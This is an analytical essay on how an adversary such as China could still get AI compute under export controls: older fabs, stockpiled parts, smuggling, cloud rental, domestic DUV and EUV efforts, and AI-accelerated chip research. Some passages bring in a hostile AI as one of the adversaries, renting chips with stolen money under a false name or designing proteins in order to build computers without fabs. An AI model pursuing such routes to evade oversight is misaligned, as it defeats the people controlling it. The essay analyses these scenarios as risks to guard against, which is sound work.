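The main change since 2020 is the price of the finished product. A B300 costs about $40,000, more than 100 times Khan and Mann's price for a large 5 nm chip. Memory, packaging and a second die explain part of the difference, and much of the rest is Nvidia's profit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B300 uses about $3,700 of electricity in three years, less than a tenth of its price. An adversary that makes its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's profit, so it could waste a lot of silicon and electricity before its costs reached those of Nvidia's customers, and its main problem would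 be finding enough power stations, machines and memory.

Chip design has also improved greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, a 16 nm chip from 2016. Denser transistors can explain only a small part of that gain. Much of it comes from circuits specialised for AI and from shorter number formats, both of which a designer could also use at 16 nm.

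### Fabs that stop at 14 nm or 28 nm

*Defying Moore* makes the most optimistic case for older fabs. It divides AI work into the part limited by arithmetic and the part limited by memory. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm could speed up arithmetic about 14.5 times, but memory speed doesn't depend on the processor's node. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time at 12 nm and nothing else speeds up, then

speedup = 1 / (0.36 + 0.64 / 14.5) = 2.5

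With slightly different assumptions, the article estimates a 2.9-fold gain for language models, far less than the eightfold gain people might expect from three generations of chipmaking.

The article also simulates a specialised 12 nm chip about the size of an H100. Across a set of standard tests, the simulated chip was 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them. But nobody has built the chip, and in the simulation it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test most like a modern language model. The simulated chip also has four stacks of HBM, which an adversary under a cut-off might not have.

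Even so, the design gives a rough idea of what a 14 nm fab could do. The simulated chip has about 60% of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024, so the same job would need about 27,000 of the simulated chips. With about 60 dies on a wafer and a yield of 44%, that would take roughly 1,000 wafers, which SMIC's advanced lines can process in a day. The chips would also need about 110,000 stacks of HBM, or 5% of what Patel and colleagues expected China's CXMT to make in 2026. A state with its own memory maker could obtain that many, but a company or a smaller country probably couldn't. Any of them would also need good designers and several years of work on software.

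At 28 nm the actor would need still more silicon and electricity. The process is simpler, with 40 to 50 mask layers instead of the 80 to 85 expected at 7 nm, and far more fabs can run it. When Khan wrote in 2020, fabs capable of 16 nm or better had only 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, was a 28 nm chip, though it could run models but not train them. At perhaps $30,000 each, Meta's H100s would cost about $500 million, so a rough estimate using Khan's tenfold penalty is that the equivalent at 28 nm might cost $5 billion or more. A determined state could pay that for one training run, but it could not keep buying at that rate to match competitors whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

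A controller that only wants to stay ahead of an adversary can therefore largely ignore fabs at 14 nm and above. Those fabs matter if the goal is to keep the adversary below the scale of a 2024 training run, but withholding high-bandwidth memory would probably work better than trying to control every old fab.

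## How far do stockpiles, smuggled chips and rented computing stretch?

An adversary that can no longer buy AI chips openly still has four sources of computing power. It can run the chips it owns until they fail, which takes years for most of them. It can assemble new chips from stockpiled parts until the parts run out. It can make chips with the machines it already has for as long as it can maintain them. It can also rent computers until the owner or a government ends the arrangement. China has used all four, and smugglers have added to its supplies of chips and memory.

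### Huawei's store of parts

An Ascend 910C contains two processor dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of the HBM stacks that Huawei stockpiled. The United States had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so in 2024 Huawei obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

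Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips.

These parts were cheap compared with finished chips. The dies cost about $170 each, and the memory for one 910C costs about $1,900 at $15 a gigabyte. Huawei could therefore get the main parts for more than 1 million H100e for perhaps $3 billion. The same computing power in finished H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost over $30 billion. A controller that monitors only finished chips can miss a very large purchase of parts.

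The store didn't last long. Epoch AI's estimate of what remained at the start of 2026 works like this:

1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which is about 166 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of packages fail, that took about 122 million gigabytes.
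3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, with the same failure rate, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the total expected in 2026 to 430,000. Making them should use up the stockpile.

If every stack had gone into a 910C, the whole stockpile would have produced about 1.3 million H100e, equal to three weeks of Nvidia's output in 2026. The stockpile probably helped Huawei most by letting it sell chips in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC learned to make the dies and CXMT prepared to make the memory.

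### Smuggled memory

After the controls took effect, some Samsung memory still reached China. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied HBM attached to chips that didn't work. Patel's team believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the distributors' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI used the same revenue figures to estimate the volume, treating sales above the usual level as smuggled memory and converting them to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Legitimate sales could also have caused the jump, and Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative.

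Even a huge increase in smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI supposed that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which at $15 a gigabyte would buy about 13 times the entire 2024 stockpile. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Still, 11 million H100e is more than half of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

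### How many finished chips do smugglers move?

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, real cloud companies set up as fronts buy large batches from server makers and send on a portion. The paper also reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

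A newer and larger estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers the period through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100e. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or overstated and raised it for undetected smuggling, on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000.
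- For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave 700,000.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both ranges are very wide. The resale estimate also largely follows the method of the earlier CNAS work, so the two are not independent. In the diversion estimate, two cases supply nearly 90% of the alleged total. One is an American prosecution over servers made by Super Micro. The other is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them, and the missing 50,000 may not all be in China.

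Customs records provide separate evidence on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide it from China, where selling these chips is legal. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is harder to explain that way.

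Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. These finds confirm that the trade exists but are weak evidence of its size, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

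### What the prosecutions reveal

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how they allegedly deceived inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors say that these were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, people involved used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. One broker has agreed to plead guilty, and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant.

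Other cases are smaller. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

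Enforcement tends to come late. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Smuggling also pays well. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in three reported cases, while the annual budget for enforcing American export controls was $55 million.

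Experts disagree about how to stop smuggling. CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. Patel and colleagues think such tracking is easy to bypass and trust inspections more, which are easier to carry out in Malaysia than in China. If the Super Micro allegations are true, inspections are also easy to bypass, at least when inspectors count boxes without checking that the servers run.

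### Machines that keep producing

A stockpile of lithography machines is much more valuable than a stockpile of parts. A machine can print wafers for decades if its owner maintains it, while each memory stack goes into only one chip.

Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT bought several years' worth of tools that year because it expected the US government to blacklist it, though this had not happened by September 2025. Patel and colleagues add that neither Japan nor the Netherlands controlled re-exports as the United States did, so a restricted machine could reach China through another country.

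By a rough calculation, one DUV machine could support about 1 million Ascend 950 chips a year, or 500,000 H100e. In three years, it would contribute more than the whole HBM stockpile. The calculation assumes that the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, for 1.4 million exposures a year. At 34 exposures per wafer, ASML's count for a 7 nm chip, that is about 41,000 finished wafers. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies, of which 35% might work, and each chip needs two. The true figure is lower, because SMIC's newest process needs more exposures, and the chips would still need memory and a fab full of other equipment.

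Memory factories benefit from stockpiled tools too. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. The best machines for stacking memory are under export controls, but Patel and colleagues say that older machines can do the same work, though more slowly, at little extra cost.

A DUV machine needs regular service. The chamber that produces its laser light wears out, as do pumps, seals and valves, and technicians have to keep the lenses and moving stages precisely adjusted. Some of this work depends on the manufacturer's parts, software and engineers, which export controls can also restrict. An owner without that help could train its own technicians and strip some machines to repair others, but it would probably lose output and yield. Chinese fabs don't publish their stocks of spare parts, so outsiders don't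 know how long they would last. Some parts may remain available. Patel and colleagues point out that Swiss firms such as VAT Group, which makes vacuum components, can still sell to China.

### Computers that belong to someone else

A company can train a model without owning any chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud, according to Patel and colleagues. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the finished models home.

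*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, though the figure comes from one analyst's rough sorting of sales data. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

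When a rental ends, the adversary is left with no hardware, and the chips' owner can end it in minutes. Patel and colleagues see this as the great advantage of renting chips to China over selling them. In practice, governments have been slower. Under the American rule of November 2026, existing rentals can continue until mid-February. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, guidance issued in May allowed data centres to keep using, until further notice, chips they had received without the required licence.

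The November rule also has gaps. A Chinese company could stay below the limit of about 760 H100s at each of 130 unlinked sites and still rent nearly 100,000 in total. It couldn't easily train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run many experiments or copies of a finished model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) notes an exemption for some systems that recommend products or posts, and the chips in such systems can often train other models.

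Chinese-owned companies in the United States provide another route. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some of them leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

A rule aimed at Chinese-headquartered companies also wouldn't stop a reckless American developer, or a hostile AI that rented chips with stolen money and a false name. To stop them, a controller would need cloud companies to check every large customer. Ending a rental doesn't undo training already done, because the customer can keep the trained model.

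### One-off reserves and steady leaks

The model from the earlier section on falling behind can compare these reserves. Take the same actor, with 1 million H100e against everyone else's 15 million, and let everyone else's stock grow 2.5-fold a year. Ignoring chip failures, the ratio of its compute to everyone else's would be:

| What the actor can still get | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
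| Nothing | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Parts for 1 million H100e, used in the first year | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 500,000 H100e a year from its own machines | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Rental of 1 million H100e, ended after one year | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Smuggled chips equal to 4% of what others buy | 5.1% | 4.2% |

A stockpile of parts delays the decline once, by only about nine months even if it doubles the actor's stock. Stockpiled machines produce new chips every year, but unless the actor can add more machines, their output stays flat while everyone else's purchases grow. Rented chips add their full computing power only until access ends.

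Smuggling is different because it can grow with the market. If the actor always gets a fraction f of what others buy, its ratio settles at f, however long the cut-off lasts. The 4% in the table is roughly China's rate in 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 smuggled H100e and world purchases of about 13 million. Smuggling kept pace with the market that year, tripling while the world's purchases rose 2.7-fold, but two years of data are weak evidence of a trend. New restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip increased demand for smuggled chips in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks recent arrests may reduce the flow.

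A steady leak of chips also prevents a controller from keeping the actor's total computing power low. If the leak equals 4% of everyone else's purchases, the actor would own nearly 10 million H100e after three years, ten times as many as when the cut-off began.

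## How long would an independent supply chain take to build?

China is further along than any other possible adversary in building its own chip supply chain. It already makes many of its etching and deposition machines, and in 2026 it began making immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses to make Huawei's chips. But Chinese EUV machines probably won't make chips in volume before the mid-2030s unless advanced AI greatly speeds up their development.

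### Which machines can China make?

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, and 25% for metrology, the equipment that measures and inspects wafers. For lithography it was 18%, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging.

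The 35% figure overstates China's independence, because every wafer has to pass through every kind of machine. A fab that can replace nine of its ten tools with Chinese ones still depends on the foreign maker of the tenth. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several Chinese chip and equipment companies jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were calling for mergers, so they had a reason to emphasize its weaknesses.

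China's biggest recent advance in lithography is in immersion DUV machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns than dry machines can. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making these machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna. The company was founded in 2023, has about $1 billion in registered capital from state-owned shareholders, and has taken on engineers from two older Chinese lithography companies.

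Five machines hardly amount to "mass production" when ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. The first ones are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy. SMIC has been testing a related machine since September 2025, and the Financial Times compared that machine to an ASML model from 2008. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that late deliveries have held back production. SMEE, one of the companies whose engineers joined Aishengna, announced an earlier machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has ever put it to use.

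Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That would be between 2028 and 2031.

Even a few machines would matter to a controller that wants to cap China's total computing power. One good DUV machine could print the processors for 500,000 H100e a year, by the same rough calculation used for SMIC's stockpiled machines. If Chinese-made machines printed a quarter as many, 20 of them could print enough for 2.5 million H100e a year, nearly three times Huawei's output in 2026. Some of the machines will go to memory makers, however, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory rather than processors.

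For the next few years, Chinese-made machines will be most useful as a backup. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop foreign firms from servicing the DUV machines that SMIC and four other Chinese companies already own. Those companies could then fall back on domestic machines, unless Japan also withheld the parts for them.

### From a light source to a production machine

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs in EUV often treat very different achievements as if they were the same. It helps to separate four stages:

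1. A light source produces EUV light with enough power, for long periods, without dirtying the mirrors around it.
2. A prototype carries that light through a set of mirrors to a mask and a wafer. It may print only slow and faulty test patterns.
3. A working scanner prints whole wafers, with each layer lined up on the last, well enough for the finished chips to function.
4. In high-volume production, many scanners run day and night for years, and the fab has adapted its masks, photoresists and other steps to them.

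ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips from its EUV machines appeared in 2019. According to TrendForce (2025), the light source, the optics, the mask and the vacuum in which the machine exposes wafers each needed around ten years of work to approach volume production. Teams can work on all four at once, but a fault in any of them holds up the whole machine.

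China's most advanced known lithography machine is a prototype in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made working chips by December 2025. Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which involves thousands of engineers.

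The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because China can't buy mirrors from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun got the light into the optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Zeiss says its own mirrors take months to produce, so even a skilled team has to wait a long time to find out whether a change worked.

Reuters also found that the team had salvaged parts from old ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. This was a sensible way to get a prototype running quickly, but China would have to produce the salvaged parts itself to make scanners in volume.

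### The light source shown in Shanghai

In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company had come out of a Tsinghua University laboratory two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In the original report, Shangguan News's *China's EUV Light-Source Prototype Is 90% Domestic*, staff at the company's stand said the system was 90% domestic, worked well enough for test exposures and was three to five years from volume production. That timetable covers only the light source, as EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) points out.

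Langdao's product page lists a source with an output above 15 watts that can run continuously for more than 100 hours, though this may not be the model on display. ASML's source had an output of 250 watts in 2018, when its machines could process 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, 15 watts is enough for 7 or 8 wafers an hour (125 × 15 / 250). Running 90% of the time, a machine at that speed would make about 60,000 passes a year, or 3% of the 2 million that Patel counted for a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

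Langdao may be even further behind, because it doesn't state where it measured the light. Each mirror absorbs some light, so a measurement near the source gives a higher figure than one taken further along the light's path. ASML has also improved since 2018, and demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025.

Other Chinese groups report stronger results. According to Tom's Hardware, a source at the Harbin Institute of Technology produces around 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines. The Harbin source makes light with an electrical discharge as well as a laser. In May 2025, TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismissed an earlier Chinese source of this type as "little more than a lightbulb", 20 times weaker than Western ones. The gap in power may have narrowed since then, but only one EUV scanner with a discharge source was ever delivered, in 2011, so a Chinese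 team that chose this method would have few Western results to copy.

### When will Chinese EUV make chips in volume?

Published forecasts range from 2028 to some time after 2036, mostly because they refer to different stages.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Official target |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Knowledge of the machine |
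| Langdao's staff | Volume production of a light source | 2029–2031 | The company's own plans |
| UBS | Development of EUV machines | After 2036 | Patents and a comparison with ASML |
| South Korean experts | A viable EUV machine | After 2036 | The gap in performance |

UBS estimates that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's machines entered mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach mass production in about 2041. Counting 18 years from the early 2025 prototype gives 2043.

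China should be faster than ASML, because it is copying a machine that works. ASML spent years on a technology that many doubted would ever be practical, while China has former ASML engineers who know which approaches succeeded, including Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML employee, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and that only the timing was in doubt. China would reach volume production around 2034 if it needed half as long as ASML, and around 2037 if it needed two-thirds as long.

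These dates are guesses, but they fit the insiders' estimate of working chips in 2030, which would leave four to seven years to turn a crude machine into a reliable product. They also roughly fit the UBS forecast. The 2028 target looks too early even for a first working chip, since the people closest to the work don't believe it will be met.

Many forecasters have an interest in the answer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", a forecast that ASML's shareholders would welcome. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors on why a Chinese prototype might get so much publicity. One suspects that Beijing wants to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. The other points out that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

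A wait until 2034 would put China at a large disadvantage. Even if everyone else's computing power grew only 1.7-fold a year, the slowest rate considered earlier, it would multiply about 70-fold in eight years. China would keep adding chips made with DUV machines during that time, but it would have to increase production at the same rate to hold its share.

### Do the controls speed up China's progress?

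Critics of export controls argue that denying a country foreign machines pushes it to build its own. The controls give Chinese toolmakers customers who used to buy abroad and give the government a reason to spend more on those toolmakers.

The memory maker YMTC, for example, got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. The threefold rise in the domestic share of equipment purchases also came in the three years after the broad controls of October 2022. Since the end of 2025 Beijing has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese makers, so even mediocre Chinese machines will have buyers.

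Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, before the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales. SMEE had been working on lithography machines since 2002.

The dates give some support to both sides. China had long wanted self-sufficiency, but it pursued that goal much more intensely after 2018. In 2019 it began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at about $420,000, and the Shenzhen project grew out of a six-year programme that began at about the same time. The controls, or the threat of them, probably made China try harder.

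But trying harder has helped China least in lithography, where foreign supply is tightest and it has never been able to buy an EUV machine, and most in etching and deposition, which are easier to copy. Since China has the most reason to build its own machines where foreign ones are hardest to get, a lack of motive isn't the main obstacle. Nor is a lack of money, since the latest Chinese national chip fund has $47.5 billion, several times what ASML spent on EUV research, and is directing more of it towards lithography and design software.

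Selling China the machines would also have helped it copy them. The Shenzhen team depended on parts from ASML's older machines, and about 100 recent graduates are working out how components from both DUV and EUV machines fit together. They would surely have learned faster with a complete modern EUV machine to take apart, and SMIC could have used other EUV machines to make better chips in the meantime. The people who told Reuters about the project said the controls had slowed China's progress for years. They wanted the project to succeed and had little reason to overstate the effect of American policy.

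ASML has lost some Chinese sales, but so far the loss has done it little harm. Its sales in China were €10.2 billion in 2024, 36% of its total (Zhang Xinyue, 2025). China's share was about 16% in the first half of 2026. If that share held all year and ASML met its forecast of €43–45 billion in total sales, it would sell China about €7 billion of equipment, roughly 30% less than in 2024, while its total sales grew. The loss would hurt more if demand for AI chips collapsed and ASML had no other buyers for its machines.

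The controls seem to have led China to replace the easier foreign tools with its own sooner, but slowed its production of advanced chips. That is a good tradeoff if the controls only need to work for ten years or less. It looks worse over a longer period, because Chinese toolmakers that have become competent will remain suppliers after the controls end.

### Thompson's case for keeping China dependent

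Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, would keep the ban on foreign chipmaking equipment for Chinese fabs, but would let China buy Nvidia's chips and let Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC.

China could destroy TSMC's fabs in Taiwan with missiles, without invading. Thompson argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy the fabs on which that AI depends. China would have more to lose from destroying them if it also relied on TSMC.

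The policy would also weaken Chinese chipmakers. Huawei and SMIC improve by making chips for paying customers, and many of those customers would probably prefer Nvidia's if they could get them. With fewer orders, SMIC would have less money and less practice.

This argument has two problems. First, dependence works only if the buyer accepts it, and Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even after the United States allowed them. Second, China would get the computing power. In the model of a cut-off, an actor that keeps buying at the same rate as everyone else never falls behind. A controller that followed Thompson's advice could impose a painful cut-off later, but by then the adversary would have a much larger stock of chips.

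Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for a controller that mainly fears a war over Taiwan and thinks China won't do anything catastrophic with more AI chips. It barely applies to a reckless company or a hostile AI, because neither threatens TSMC with missiles and either might need to be supplied with chips only once.

### Could AI do the research faster?

All of these forecasts assume that people do most of the work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines what might happen if AI systems did it instead. It describes one feedback loop in which AI improves its own software and two that involve hardware.

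In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing fabs then make better chips, which run more and better AI to do more research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the fabs, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how much progress each unit of research buys. Let r be the number of times chip performance doubles when total research effort doubles. If the amount of AI research grows in step with chip performance, then

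time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and if r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. Forethought estimates from historical data that r has been about 5 for computing performance per dollar, but expects it to be lower if only the thinking part of research grows. If r were 2 and the first doubling took a year, the second would take 8.5 months and the third would take six.

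Without delays, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into about three and a half years, but real factories can't be built or refitted that fast. Training a new AI model takes about three months, while fitting a new technology into a fab and printing a useful number of chips takes many months. Building a fab takes years, because it needs a vast clean building, power and water supplies, and hundreds of complicated machines that other factories must first make. The chip-production loop therefore has the longest delay of the three.

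Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself, and about an 80% chance that the chip-production loop is. These rough judgements leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so they don't account for a cut-off.

The chip-technology loop also helps whoever owns the best fabs. If AI doubled the performance of every new chip, Nvidia would gain more than 20 times as much computing power from its 2026 output as Huawei would. An adversary without good fabs would gain far more from AI that could work out how to build an EUV machine.

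How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work is design and analysis, and how much is making parts and running tests. Suppose an EUV programme would take human engineers ten years, split evenly between the two. If AI makes design and analysis ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes 5.5 years (0.5 + 5). If good planning also halves the time for physical work, it takes three years. Nobody knows the true split, but the example shows that even much faster design and analysis could leave years of physical work.

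An average fab takes about three to four months to finish a 7 nm chip. Engineers can test a few layers at a time and run many experiments in parallel, and a very capable AI could learn more from each one. But some faults appear only in a finished chip, so finding them takes at least one full pass through the fab. Forethought also expects AI to master chip research later than software research, because experienced researchers pass much of the knowledge to their apprentices without it ever being recorded in the training data.

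### Robots that build more robots

Fabs would take less time to build if robots could build factories very quickly. According to the "industrial explosion" argument, this could happen across the whole physical economy in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

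Proponents think that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. They base this partly on American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half that of its physical capital. At that rate, it could duplicate its capital in two years, and running the factories day and night under better management might cut that to one.

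If its industry doubled every year, an adversary with a tenth of the industry it needs for a complete chip supply chain would get there in a little over three years, and one with a hundredth in under seven. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry, so it would start far ahead of a company or a hostile AI that controls only data centres. Forethought suggests that an explosion involving all three loops might favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, including China.

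The estimate is much too optimistic for the early years of a chip industry, though. An average for all manufacturing treats every kind of capital as interchangeable, but a factory that makes lorries can't make Zeiss mirrors, however many robots it has. The adversary would first need one working example of each specialised machine, and until then it would face the same research problems as the engineers in Shenzhen. Once it had those machines, robots could copy them far faster than ASML builds them now, and a controller could no longer count on production staying slow.

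### A route that needs no fabs

Some people who worry about superintelligence argue that this reasoning underestimates it, because an AI far more intelligent than any human would not copy ASML. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that such an AI might design proteins, order them from commercial laboratories and use them to assemble tiny machines that build whatever it needs, including computers.

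Physics doesn't rule this out. The human brain computes a great deal on about 20 watts, and it grows without any lithography. Forethought thinks chips might improve about a millionfold in energy efficiency before they reach a basic physical limit, so today's methods are probably far from the best possible.

The harder question is whether an AI could find such a method mostly by thinking. Cells can build intricate structures, but that doesn't provide a design for a computer that can run an existing AI model. The AI would have to predict how billions of molecules behave together with almost no errors, or run experiments and correct its mistakes. Experiments take time, equipment and usually human help, so people would have some chance of noticing them.

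Human inventors already have ideas for making chips without EUV, and their experience suggests that much of the time goes into scaling up production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes a machine from Hangzhou that draws patterns with a beam of electrons. Its makers report lines of 8 nm, finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. But the beam draws a pattern bit by bit, while an EUV machine prints a large area in a single scan, so the Hangzhou machine would be far too slow to replace one. A Chinese start-up plans to make 5 nm-class chips by 2029 from materials only a few atoms thick, according to CNews' *China Launches Production of 5 nm Chips Without EUV Machines* (2026). It still has to show that it can make billions of transistors from these materials with hardly any faults.

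A superintelligence might solve these problems much faster than people have, but nobody can reliably estimate how much faster. If it could solve them in weeks with ordinary laboratory supplies, control of TSMC and ASML would offer almost no protection. If it needed several years of experiments and specialised equipment, a cut-off would still delay it, and the people enforcing the cut-off would have to watch laboratories as well as fabs.

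## How much does algorithmic progress weaken the limit?

An adversary that can't get new chips can still get more out of its old ones by improving its software. A complete cut-off would delay a hundredfold gain by about two years on a low estimate of how fast software improves, and by about three months on a high one. Both figures are based on the assumption that software improves as quickly on a fixed stock of chips as on a growing one, which probably overstates the adversary's progress unless AI takes over most of the research.

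### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new training method reaches the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines software and hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If an actor has 1 million H100e and its methods have become three times as efficient since the cut-off, it can train as if it had 3 million. These gains include better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

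Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from models that already exist. The best-known attempt is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of data used to train it, D. Then they let both become more useful with each passing year:

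effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

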